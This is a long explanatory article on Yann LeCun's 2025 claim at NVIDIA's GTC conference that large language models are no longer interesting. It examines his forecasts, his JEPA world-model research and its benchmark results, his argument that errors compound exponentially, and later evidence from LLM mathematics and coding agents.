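# Yann LeCun's 2025 GTC claim that large language models are no longer interesting

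## What LeCun and Dally said in March 2025

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the neural networks behind modern artificial intelligence. In March 2025 he was chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. At a conference run by the chipmaker NVIDIA that month, he said he was "not so interested in LLMs anymore". LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Along with this statement of personal interest, LeCun made several claims about what LLMs can do and a handful of dated forecasts, some of which could turn out right and others wrong. News outlets took the remark as a verdict on the whole technology, because Meta was building LLMs itself and most of the industry was betting on them.

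A large language model is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting the next token of text. Its developers then train it further to make it useful. Tokens are mostly words and pieces of words, drawn from a fixed list that LeCun says usually has about 100,000 entries. He explained how these models produce text in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Given a text, the model assigns a probability to every token on its list. It then picks one, with more probable tokens more likely to be picked, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

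A reasoning model is an LLM trained further, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed), to work through a problem at length before it answers. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. LeCun wants to build a world model. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported, he defined it as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. A machine with such a model could plan by trying out actions in it before taking any.

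### The exchange and its wording

GTC, NVIDIA's main developer conference, ran from 17 to 21 March 2025 in San Jose, California, according to Valle (2025) in *Generative AI Watch*. LeCun shared the stage with Bill Dally, a computer architect and NVIDIA's chief scientist. Dally has more than 120 patents, according to the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials. The session was titled *Frontiers of AI and Computing* (2025), and NVIDIA's *Researchers/Educators (GTC 2025)* (2025) billed it as a talk on where deep learning meets high-performance computing.

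Dally asked what had been the most exciting development in AI over the past year. LeCun replied that he had lost interest in LLMs and named four questions he thought were better: how to get machines to understand the physical world, have persistent memory, reason, and plan.

This account of the conversation rests on HackerNoon's English article, *Meta’s AI Boss Just Called LLMs ‘Simplistic’*, and a long Chinese summary that BlockTempo published the following month. They agree on the main points, but the English quotations may contain a few wrong words. The article misspells JEPA, LeCun's own design for world models, as "JAPA" throughout. It also quotes him telling a chip company's chief scientist that "we're going to need all the competition we can get", whereas in BlockTempo's summary he asks for all the computing power he can get. Both look like automatic transcription errors.

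According to BlockTempo's paraphrase, LeCun said LLMs had largely become something that industry product teams improve at the margin, with bigger datasets, more computing power and synthetic data (training text that models generate). Neither write-up reports that Dally agreed.

Dally may have been pushing back at one point. According to BlockTempo, one observation was that tokens can stand for anything. A self-driving car's model can take in sensor readings as tokens and output driving commands as tokens, so it is in some sense reasoning about the physical world, at least about where it is safe to drive. BlockTempo includes this in its paraphrase of LeCun, as a concession before he objects that discrete tokens have limits. It reads more naturally as pushback from Dally, since it challenges the position LeCun was defending, but the summary does not settle who said it.

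### A preference and several claims

Benchmark results can't refute LeCun's statement that he is no longer interested in LLMs. This was also the newest part of what he said. A year before, he had said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he was not calling LLMs useless or uninteresting. But he was already steering other people away from them in 2024. At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he advised builders of new AI systems to leave LLMs alone because they were "in the hands of large companies" and newcomers had nothing to bring, VentureBeat reported. That is career advice, and it could be good advice even if LLMs kept improving for years. Taste probably plays a part as well. LeCun made his name in computer vision, and he told Fridman that many colleagues with that interest think AI has to be embodied, while people who come from language processing, the branch of AI that produced LLMs, don't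 necessarily agree.

Unlike LeCun's lack of interest in LLMs, his claim that they were improving only at the margin can be checked by measuring the improvements. BlockTempo's version of his list (data, computing power, synthetic data) leaves out reinforcement learning, which had produced the reasoning models that others at the conference were talking about. He may have considered those marginal too, or the summary may have omitted part of what he said.

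The four questions cover abilities that LeCun had listed for Fridman in March 2024 as essential characteristics of intelligent behaviour. He said then that LLMs could do none of them or only "in a very primitive way". His slides for a Harvard talk that month give nearly the same list of what current AI lacks: world models, common sense, memory, reasoning and hierarchical planning (LeCun, 2024). In January 2025 he made the claim without that qualification. In *Debating Technology*, the transcript of a session at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, he says that LLMs are "not capable of any of this" and compares attempts to add such abilities to bolting on warts.

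LeCun's GTC wording, that the four are more interesting questions, was the mildest of the three. Someone can find planning a better research topic than LLMs without believing that LLMs will never plan. LeCun believes something close to both, but only the second belief can be tested. His list stayed the same between March 2024 and March 2025, although OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek released their first reasoning models during that year.

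According to BlockTempo, LeCun called the current methods for getting LLMs to reason "simplistic". HackerNoon's headline has him applying the word to LLMs in general, but the phrase quoted in the article, "simplistic way of viewing reasoning", fits the narrower reading better. He objected in particular to systems that generate many sequences of tokens and then use a second neural network to choose the best.

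LeCun called it "nonsense" to think that scaling up LLMs, or having them produce thousands of such sequences, would lead to human-level intelligence. (He prefers the term advanced machine intelligence, or AMI, to artificial general intelligence because he considers human intelligence highly specialised.) According to BlockTempo, he allowed that AI might soon reach doctoral level in particular fields but insisted that all-round human ability was much further off. An LLM that matched people across the board, mainly because of scale, would therefore prove him wrong, but a model that beat the experts in one subject would not.

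He has kept to this version of the claim since. Later in 2025 he complained that people had misreported him. He had called LLMs a dead end only "if you are interested in reaching human-level AI", according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. At VivaTech in 2026 he granted that LLMs were useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but he still did not think they would lead to human-level intelligence, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

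### Llama, and NVIDIA's own message

The timing was awkward for LeCun's employer, Meta, which was celebrating a billion downloads of Llama, its family of LLMs that anyone can download and adapt. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, called the figure "a vote of confidence in open-source AI". The reporter Anshika Mathews, in AIM Research's *Yann LeCun Calls LLMs ‘Token Generators’ While Llama Hits a Billion Downloads*, called Meta's position contradictory and took the downloads as evidence that LLMs were not becoming obsolete.

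The downloads are weak evidence for that. They measure demand in 2025, which LeCun did not dispute. He cited the same billion downloads with approval on stage, as an argument for open models. He also forecast that proprietary AI platforms would disappear. Llama was not his project, and he said in a 2026 podcast that he had had no technical influence on it, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*.

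There was still a real disagreement inside Meta, and it soon became public. In June 2025 the company invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling firm Scale AI and put its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun, who had reported to the chief product officer, now reported to Wang. Fortune (2025) described the change as a sign of a deeper strategic divide when it covered his reported departure that November. He went on to become executive chairman of a new company, AMI Labs, which works on world models. He therefore had a business to promote when he made his 2026 statements, unlike in March 2025.

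NVIDIA was promoting both the kind of AI LeCun favoured and the kind he dismissed. NVIDIA's *GTC 2025* (2025) reports that the company's founder, Jensen Huang, said in his keynote that reasoning models and agents were accelerating demand for computing. A reasoning model generates about a hundred times more tokens than an ordinary one, according to *NVIDIA at GTC 2025*, and each token takes computing power. Huang also announced a general-purpose model for humanoid robots.

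NVIDIA's brochure *GTC2025 Highlights* (2025) claims that AI can now "reason, plan, and act". It presents "physical AI" as the step after that, by which NVIDIA means machines able to make sense of their surroundings and get around in them. The brochure treats the reasoning and planning on LeCun's list as already achieved, but agrees with him that the physical world is still to come. Dally's company had little to lose from the argument in any case, since LeCun told him that reasoning with world models would be very expensive to run.

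### The forecasts and their dates

LeCun gave three rough timelines at GTC. He expected researchers to have a good handle on AMI, meaning systems that use abstract world models to reason and plan, "at least at a small scale" within three to five years. Human-level AI might follow within a decade or so. He also expected papers that looked obscure and academic in 2025 to excite the wider field in about five years. He warned that AI researchers had predicted human-level machines within a decade many times before and had been wrong each time, which is a reason to be equally suspicious of his own estimate.

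LeCun made his better-known forecast, that within five years "nobody in their right mind" would use LLMs, at Davos on 23 January 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Debating Technology / Davos 2025* (2025). It is often quoted with his GTC remarks, but neither write-up of the GTC conversation includes it. AIM Research's article on GTC combines the forecast with the conference remarks in a sentence that doesn't make clear where he said it, which may be how the two became mixed up.

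Most retellings of the Davos line also omit a qualifier. The World Economic Forum's transcript is garbled at this point, but LeCun evidently meant that nobody would use LLMs as the central component of an AI system. An LLM could still turn another system's conclusions into sentences. LeCun caused some of the confusion himself, since later in the same session he said without qualification that LLMs were "not going to be with us five years from now".

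| Occasion | Forecast | Falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Davos, January 2025 | No human-level AI within two years | January 2027 |
| Davos, January 2025 | A new kind of AI architecture emerges within three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| Davos, January 2025 | Nobody sensible uses an LLM as the central component of an AI system within five years | January 2030 |
| GTC, March 2025 | World-model systems that reason and plan work at small scale within three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
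| GTC, March 2025 | The wider field gets excited about papers that are now obscure, in about five years | About 2030 |
| GTC, March 2025 | Human-level AI, possibly, within a decade or so | About 2035 |
| Podcast with Jacob Effron, 2026 | The industry recognises the shift away from LLMs | Early 2027 |

Some of these forecasts are much easier to score than others. "Small scale" is vague, and a laboratory demonstration might already satisfy it. The forecast about the central component is more specific, although people could disagree about what counts as central when a product combines several models. At Davos he also made the new architecture conditional on his own group's plan succeeding on the timetable it hoped for. The replacement of LLMs presumably depends on that too, since something has to replace them.

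At GTC, LeCun predicted that the field would become excited about the work he favoured by about 2030. In the 2026 podcast with Effron, after he had left Meta, he gave an earlier date, predicting that the industry would recognise the change of paradigm by early 2027. That would require much less than replacing LLMs, since companies could start funding world models in earnest while still running every product they sell on an LLM.

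## LeCun's case for world models

LeCun spent at least ten years trying to get neural networks to learn from video. He hoped that a network that learned to predict what happens next would also learn how the world works, for instance that space has three dimensions and that objects move independently. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, he admits he was surprised that such a simple kind of prediction worked so well for text. His case for world models starts with why video was much harder.

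### The trouble with pixels

A language model can handle uncertainty about the next word by assigning a probability to each token in its finite vocabulary. If a network instead has to predict the next frames of a video as the camera pans slowly across a room, it can infer that the wall will continue and that there will probably be more chairs, but not what the faces of the people about to come into view look like, because the earlier frames don't contain that information.

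There are also far too many possible frames to give each one a probability, and LeCun says nobody knows how to represent a useful distribution over them. A network that has to predict a single frame tends to produce a blurry average of the possibilities. It uses much of its capacity on details that no amount of training would let it predict correctly.

Several groups have tried to treat video like text, cutting frames into small squares and turning each into a vector that a large model can process like a word. "Frankly, it doesn't work that well," LeCun told Manyika. He would rather copy scientists, whose predictions depend largely on choosing what to represent. The ideal gas law, for example, predicts a gas's pressure from its temperature, volume and quantity, and ignores the position of every molecule. Similarly, the paths of planets that seem to move backwards across the sky are hard to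 predict until you describe both the planets and the Earth as circling the Sun.

### Predicting representations

In JEPA, the joint embedding predictive architecture that LeCun proposed in 2022, a network learns to make that choice itself. For example, the data might consist of a stretch of video *x*, its continuation *y*, and an action *a* that someone or something performs in between.

1. An encoder *E* turns *x* into a representation *E(x)*, a list of numbers.
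2. The encoder, or a close copy of it, turns *y* into *E(y)*, which serves as the target.
3. A predictor *P* takes *E(x)* and *a* and outputs a guess at *E(y)*.
4. Training adjusts the networks to shrink the distance between guess and target, ‖*P*(*E(x)*, *a*) − *E(y)*‖.

Many versions leave out the action and predict hidden parts of a video. In either case, the network never generates a frame. Because the encoder learns together with the predictor, it can drop details that make the target hard to predict. As Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) explain in *V-JEPA 2*, the encoder can keep the path of a moving object and ignore the exact position of each blade of grass.

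That freedom has a drawback, which researchers call collapse. If the encoder outputs the same numbers for every input, the prediction error is zero but the representation is useless. A good part of the JEPA literature is about preventing this.

Assran and colleagues compute the target with a second encoder whose weights are a slow running average of the first one's, and they stop the training signal from passing through it. This works in practice, but it doesn't specify what the representations should look like. A simpler option is to freeze a pretrained encoder. *CF-JEPA* (2026) lists this alongside two methods that add a penalty to the training objective. VICReg penalises representations whose numbers don't vary from input to input or duplicate one another. SIGReg pushes the representations of all inputs towards a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution that is equally wide in every direction,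 which heavily penalises a constant output.

SIGReg comes from *LeJEPA* (2025), by LeCun and Randall Balestriero of Brown University. Researchers usually test an image encoder by freezing it and training only a simple linear classifier on top. In this test, LeJEPA encoders with 0.3 billion and 0.6 billion parameters scored 77.1% and 78.5% respectively on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. Training also ran smoothly at 1.8 billion parameters without careful tuning. This was useful engineering progress, since earlier JEPAs relied on tricks that nobody fully understood, but recognising images is still far from planning.

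### From prediction to planning

A system can plan by search if its predictor accepts actions as input. The system encodes a picture of the goal, then proposes sequences of actions and uses the predictor to estimate where each would lead. It chooses the sequence whose predicted end state is closest to the goal's representation.

V-JEPA 2 searches by sampling many action sequences at random, keeping those that end closest to the goal, sampling again around them, and repeating. The robot performs only the first action of the best sequence. It then takes a new picture and plans again, so errors have less chance to build up.

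LeCun regards this as the proper form of reasoning, and generating many token sequences and picking the best as a very primitive version of it. In the lecture that Brown University reported, he also argued on safety grounds that an agent that can't predict the consequences of its actions has a bad, and possibly dangerous, way of choosing them.

Assran and colleagues tried the method on real robot arms. They trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, froze it, and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of robot video with a record of the arm's position in each frame. The clips were not labeled with the task or whether the attempt had succeeded. The team then ran the model on arms of the same make in two laboratories absent from the training data. In three reaching tests, the arm got within 4 cm of its target every time. The system could also pick up unfamiliar objects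 and put them down elsewhere.

Sixty-two hours is very little robot data, and this is probably the best single demonstration of LeCun's design. But people did part of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the finished job. The system moved from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps, so the model did not have to work out that it must grasp an object before moving it.

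To address this, LeCun proposes a hierarchical model in which higher levels would discard more detail and predict further ahead, leaving short-term movements to lower levels. V-JEPA 2 plans at only one level.

### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun also argues for learning from video by comparing how much data LLMs and children take in. A large LLM trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or 9 × 10¹³ bytes at roughly three bytes per token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as the LLM.

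A child takes in about as much data in four years of looking as there is in nearly all the text a company can gather. LeCun concludes that text is too narrow a source for human-level intelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he argued at a Paris conference in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. According to the headline, the child sees more of the world than ChatGPT, but the two take in roughly the same number of bytes.

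The arithmetic is correct, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By this count, a child who stares at a bedroom wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, equivalent to more than two billion tokens of text. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, whereas people write largely to tell each other things they don't already know. LeCun could correctly reply that a predictor learns from redundancy, since pure noise contains many bytes but nothing to learn. But then the comparison should be between the amounts of learnable structure in each source, which his calculation doesn't estimate.

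Another problem for the argument is that people born blind learn to reason, plan and find their way around with little or no input from the optic nerves. This suggests that the volume of visual data matters less than the calculation implies. It doesn't show that text would be enough, because they still have touch, hearing and their own movements.

### What the video models learned about physics

A month before GTC, LeCun and his colleagues at Meta published some of their best evidence that video can teach a network physics. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from research on infants. They showed V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, pairs of videos that matched except for one impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. V-JEPA predicted the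 representation of the coming frames, and the researchers measured the error. They marked V-JEPA correct if the error was larger for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. A network that predicted pixels did barely better than untrained networks, and so did two LLMs that accept video, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers tested the LLMs differently, by asking them which video was impossible. Both LLMs also date from 2024, so their scores are little guide to the LLMs of late 2026. The comparison with the pixel predictor is fairer, although the two networks had different training data. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites a later study with a similar finding, that predicting rather than reconstructing the input is what makes a video model's representations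 useful for choosing actions.

Garrido and colleagues also found that V-JEPA scored above 70% on every property they considered in one experiment after training on only 128 hours of unique video, shown many times over. This supports the case for JEPA but casts some doubt on the calculation about the four-year-old, which assumes that the quantity of visual data is what matters. V-JEPA also performed close to chance on collisions and on whether solid objects can pass through each other. The researchers suggested several explanations, including that a system may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact.

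In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), Su, LeGris and colleagues tested the child comparison more directly. They trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They tested it on IntPhys2, a harder benchmark with moving cameras, shadows and more natural obstructions.

| Model | Training video | IntPhys2 accuracy |
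|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, children's head cameras | 472 hours | 50% |
| V-JEPA, online tutorials | 128 hours | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1 million hours | 52% |
| Pixel predictor, children's head cameras | 472 hours | 53% |
| People | | 96% |

None of the models did much better than guessing. The head-camera result is not decisive by itself, because 472 hours is only 3% of a four-year-old's waking life and the recordings leave out what the children felt and did. V-JEPA 2's score is more damaging, because the model had trained on more than sixty times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake and still couldn't reliably distinguish possible events from impossible ones.

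LeCun can fairly say that this counts against the current networks, not against learning from the senses. Su and colleagues themselves think that data on an agent's own movements might help. But if so, the networks need something other than more video. Assran and colleagues had also found little benefit from more video on easier tests, where raising the number of training videos from 2 million to 22 million improved average accuracy by one percentage point.

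### A theorem and a colour change

In late May 2026, LeCun co-authored two preprints that show the strengths and weaknesses of his programme. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) starts from a world with hidden variables, such as an object's position and speed, which a camera scrambles into pixels. It examines whether a LeJEPA encoder will recover those variables from the pixels alone.

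They proved that it will if the variables are independent, follow a Gaussian distribution and change from moment to moment in a simple random way. The encoder that best satisfies the training objective then outputs the true variables, up to a rotation or reflection. This is because training rewards outputs that stay correlated from one moment to the next. If a hidden variable has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value, a quadratic distortion of it has a correlation of only 0.81 and a cubic one 0.73, so any distortion lowers the score. Rotations and reflections leave distances unchanged, so a planner that only measures distances will find the same plan in the representation as in the real world.

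A converse theorem shows that, within the class of worlds they studied, the Gaussian is the only distribution that gives this guarantee. The team tested this on a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian, the match between representation and truth reached 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they used recordings of the arm pursuing goals, it never rose above 0.5. This is a serious restriction because useful robots spend their time pursuing goals, and the team recommends collecting training data through something closer to random exploration. The theorem also covers only the encoder, so the effects of actions still have to be learned separately.

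The other preprint, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), tests trained models. It presents a shared platform for comparing world models and reports results for several of them on Push-T, a simulated task in which the system pushes a T-shaped block into place. The best was *LeWorldModel* (2026), a small JEPA that much of the same team had released in March. It succeeded 94% of the time under familiar conditions, against 75% for a system that imitated expert demonstrations. On a task with cubes, the imitator did better, with 84% against LeWorldModel's 72%.

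The team then changed only the look of Push-T. LeWorldModel scored just 50.8% in this test before any change. Recolouring the background cut that to 6%, and recolouring the pushing object cut it to 12%. The main appeal of JEPA is that it should discard irrelevant detail, but the training objective only encourages an encoder to drop what it can't predict. A background that stays the same colour throughout a video is perfectly predictable, so the objective doesn't encourage the encoder to ignore it.

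Maes and colleagues also noticed that a model's prediction error was a poor guide to whether its plans would work. In October, *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026), a dedicated study, reached the same conclusion. Training checks predictions one step at a time on familiar data, while planning chains many predictions together and reaches situations the data barely cover. The study also found that changing only the evaluation's random seed could shift a model's success rate by up to 26 percentage points. Small differences between world models in this literature, including LeWorldModel's two-point lead over its nearest rival on Push-T, therefore mean very little.

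LeCun's case also has theoretical support from outside his circle. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a JEPA's training error to bound how much worse its plans can be than the best possible ones. This is compatible with the October result, since the bound doesn't rank the models that fall within it. In their experiments, predicting representations held up better than predicting raw inputs when observations were unpredictable, as LeCun's argument about the panning camera would suggest.

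### AMI Labs

LeCun co-founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta at the end of 2025. The company announced a $1.03 billion seed round on 9 March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). NVIDIA is among the backers. Alexandre LeBrun runs AMI Labs from Paris as chief executive. He co-founded the health-AI company Nabla and once worked under LeCun at Meta.

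In early June the company had about a dozen staff and no product, and it does not appear to have released one by December. It had offices in New York by the autumn (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The investors seem to have paid for a long research programme, so the lack of a product after nine months is weak evidence against that programme.

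LeCun published his 2026 research at least partly through his university post, signing both May preprints as a professor at New York University, with co-authors from several other institutions. On 29 October he and Balestriero posted another study. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, it reported that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. That supports his view that size isn't all that matters. But a model still has to turn that picture into better plans, and the Push-T results show how easily a JEPA can fail to do so.

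## Whether language models can reason and plan

LeCun's critics think LLMs were just becoming interesting when he turned away from them. Two months before GTC, DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and inspect. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, pointed out that R1 was an ordinary LLM underneath. It predicted one token after another, and DeepSeek had not built in any explicit rules of logic.

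A sister model, R1-Zero, had learned to reason about as well without studying any worked examples. It wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and DeepSeek rewarded the chains of thought that succeeded. Another team needed only about 1,000 examples to get a model to solve non-trivial mathematics problems. To antirez, this suggested that predicting text had already taught LLMs what they needed for reasoning. If so, nobody in March 2025 knew how much more reasoning ability reinforcement learning could bring out, which sounds more like a research question than a job for product teams.

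In an interview released during the conference, Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* (2025), LeCun granted that reasoning models' chains of thought work to some extent, because they make the model spend more computation on a question. But he didn't count this as real reasoning, which he described as a search through possible solutions with some way of telling when one solves the problem. He said LLMs have no such mechanism inside them, so engineers have to build it on top. People can reason without words, for instance when they imagine turning a cube by 90 degrees.

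In a later post, antirez argued that a chain of thought is a kind of internal search. It brings relevant information into the text the model is working from, and reinforcement learning teaches the model to choose tokens that lead to a useful answer. LeCun is right that this looks nothing like imagining a cube. This difference matters if the aim is to copy how animals think, but much less if the question is which problems an LLM can solve.

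### Did LeCun move his line?

In an interview published by Newsweek in April 2025, LeCun said he expected LLMs to be largely obsolete within five years, according to a repost titled *Yann LeCun on JEPA* (2025). Programmers argued about the interview online, and many were more interested in his record than in his new forecast.

According to one critic, LeCun first described LLMs as elaborate machines for calculating word probabilities, then said they could only repeat their training data and would never solve new problems. When reasoning models did solve new problems, by this critic's account, LeCun said that human-level AI would need something more. Others added that someone whose predictions keep failing should doubt the theory behind them as well as the latest prediction.

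His defenders replied that the theory is a prediction about architecture. If LeCun's core belief is that LLMs won't lead to human-level AI, then no single new skill refutes it. One of them cited the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who thought scientists could reasonably protect the core of a theory by adjusting the assumptions around it. But Lakatos also wanted the adjustments to produce new predictions that come true, and he thought poorly of theories whose supporters only explain away results afterward.

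LeCun's public statements partly support the critics. Between March 2024 and January 2025, he dropped the qualification from his claim that LLMs can't reason or plan, even though the models had got better at reasoning. In October 2026 he made an exception for mathematics and software. He still holds that LLMs won't reach human-level intelligence, and nothing has refuted that so far.

In *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, himself a prominent sceptic of LLMs, also calls LeCun's views on them inconsistent over time. Marcus is hardly a neutral judge, because he was complaining that the press credits LeCun with other people's arguments.

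### The exponential argument

LeCun's main technical argument is that an LLM's errors build up. *Ask HN* (2025), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, summarised it a week before GTC: an LLM may go wrong each time it chooses a token, and the errors compound in a way that no mathematical technique can contain.

LeCun called it hopeless to generate many token sequences and select the best, because long answers would take too many attempts. If each step of an answer is right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the whole, an answer of *n* steps is right with probability *pⁿ*. A system that generates complete answers until it gets a good one therefore needs 1/*pⁿ* attempts on average. At 90% per step, a 20-step answer takes about 8 attempts, but a 200-step answer takes about 1.4 billion. In the podcast, LeCun compared this method to writing a program by generating instructions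 more or less at random and testing the results.

The arithmetic is right, but the result is extremely sensitive to the error rate. At 99% accuracy per step, the 200-step answer takes an average of only 7.5 attempts. The number of attempts is roughly *e* raised to the power of the error rate times the length, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can write answers ten times as long in about the same number of attempts. Reinforcement learning reduces the error rate. For any given model, the number of attempts still grows exponentially with length, but the length at which it becomes prohibitive keeps increasing.

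LeCun's formula also assumes that errors are independent, which he told Fridman in 2024 was a very strong assumption. And it leaves no room for correction. Someone who slips in a calculation may notice three lines later and go back, and reasoning models often do the same in their chains of thought. The effect on the cost is enormous:

| Chance that each step is right | When the system detects mistakes | Average work for a correct 200-step answer |
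|---|---|---|
| 90% | At the end | 1.4 billion complete attempts |
| 99% | At the end | 7.5 complete attempts |
| 90% | After every 20 steps | As many steps as 8.2 complete attempts |
| 90% | After every step | As many steps as 1.1 complete attempts |

The last two rows optimistically assume a perfect checker. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, and the system checks every step, never rejects a correct one and catches 99% of the wrong ones, about 80% of its 200-step answers will be right. If it catches only 90% of the wrong steps, the share falls to 11%. Whether long reasoning can work therefore depends mostly on how well a system recognises its own mistakes, which will differ a lot between, say, algebra and business strategy.

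LeCun would prefer a system that scores whole answers, calling the score an answer's energy, and searches for an answer with low energy. Such a system would not have to commit to one token at a time. It would still need a score that reliably separates good answers from bad ones, which is much the same problem as building a good checker.

One participant in the April argument also noted that some language models don't write one token at a time, and that they don't reason significantly better than those that do. Such models were new, so this is only a rough test, but it suggests that writing in order isn't the main obstacle to reasoning.

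LeCun has continued to make this argument. At a later New York University seminar, PPC Land reported, he called auto-regressive LLMs, which generate each token from the ones before it, doomed. According to Digital Watch, he also said later in 2025 that LLMs use a fixed amount of computation for every response, however hard the question. Computation is roughly fixed for each token, but not for a whole response, because a reasoning model can write a much longer chain of thought for a harder problem. LeCun had acknowledged this in March.

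### Retrieving and inventing

In the March podcast, LeCun said LLMs were very good at retrieving known solutions, not good at solving new problems, and "certainly not good at all" at asking good questions. "In their purest form", he said, "they are incapable of inventing new things." He added that a future system might feel like having someone with a PhD beside you, but it would really be a gigantic memory.

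Results in mathematics have since made this very hard to defend. FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. The problems are original, so a model can't look up the solutions. Still, the people who wrote them already knew the answers, and someone determined to defend LeCun could say that a large enough memory contains all the necessary techniques.

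That defence doesn't work for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem in which you must set *n* variables to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis held that even the best possible algorithm needs time that grows exponentially with *n*, and computer scientists had built many results on it.

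In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal version of Claude, its LLM, had found the core algorithm with no human input. There was no known solution for either model to retrieve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so people could evidently understand the idea as well as verify it.

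The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a more famous example but weaker evidence of what an LLM can do alone. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved it with Claude. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, probably more Lean than people have ever written, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers.

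Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but objects to the idea that AI did it alone. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus thinks current AI could not have managed without him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Both accounts could be right, since Alpöge's choice of approach may have been essential even if Claude did mathematics that he could not have done.

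Mathematicians have also complained that they can't learn much from the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge published no ordinary paper to explain it and gave its length as 60,000 pages. Much of that length was unnecessary, since a version posted on 25 November had only 76,000 lines and also passed the computer checks, according to the mathematician Michael Rubinstein. An unreadable proof is less useful, but it is no more likely to be the product of retrieval.

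Results like these are partly due to Lean, which can certify a finished proof and reject a faulty intermediate result before a model builds on it, as in the rows of the table where the system checks its work along the way. Lean doesn't suggest what to try, so the models and the mathematicians had to do that. An LLM with a proof checker fits LeCun's description of reasoning quite well, since it searches for solutions and can check whether it has found one.

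LeCun could fairly object to how much computation language models need to reason. According to Live Science, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to find its September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is about a century of working time for a single agent. This may be an inefficient way to reason, as he said in the podcast, but it did produce a solution.

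People had chosen all of these problems, so the results contradict what LeCun said about solving new problems but not what he said about asking good questions.

### Agents that write software

In March 2025, LeCun told the Big Technology Podcast that everyone was talking about agents but nobody knew how to build them except by having them repeat plans from their training.

As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are much less reliable at producing work that someone would accept without changes. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, measures whether a project's maintainers would merge an AI-written change. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Google DeepMind said in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes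 still needed a person to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported.

Even a 49.1% success rate on long tasks is a problem for the exponential argument. If a change takes 200 steps and any uncorrected mistake makes it fail, that rate requires each step to be right 99.6% of the time. The agents are either making very few mistakes or fixing many of them.

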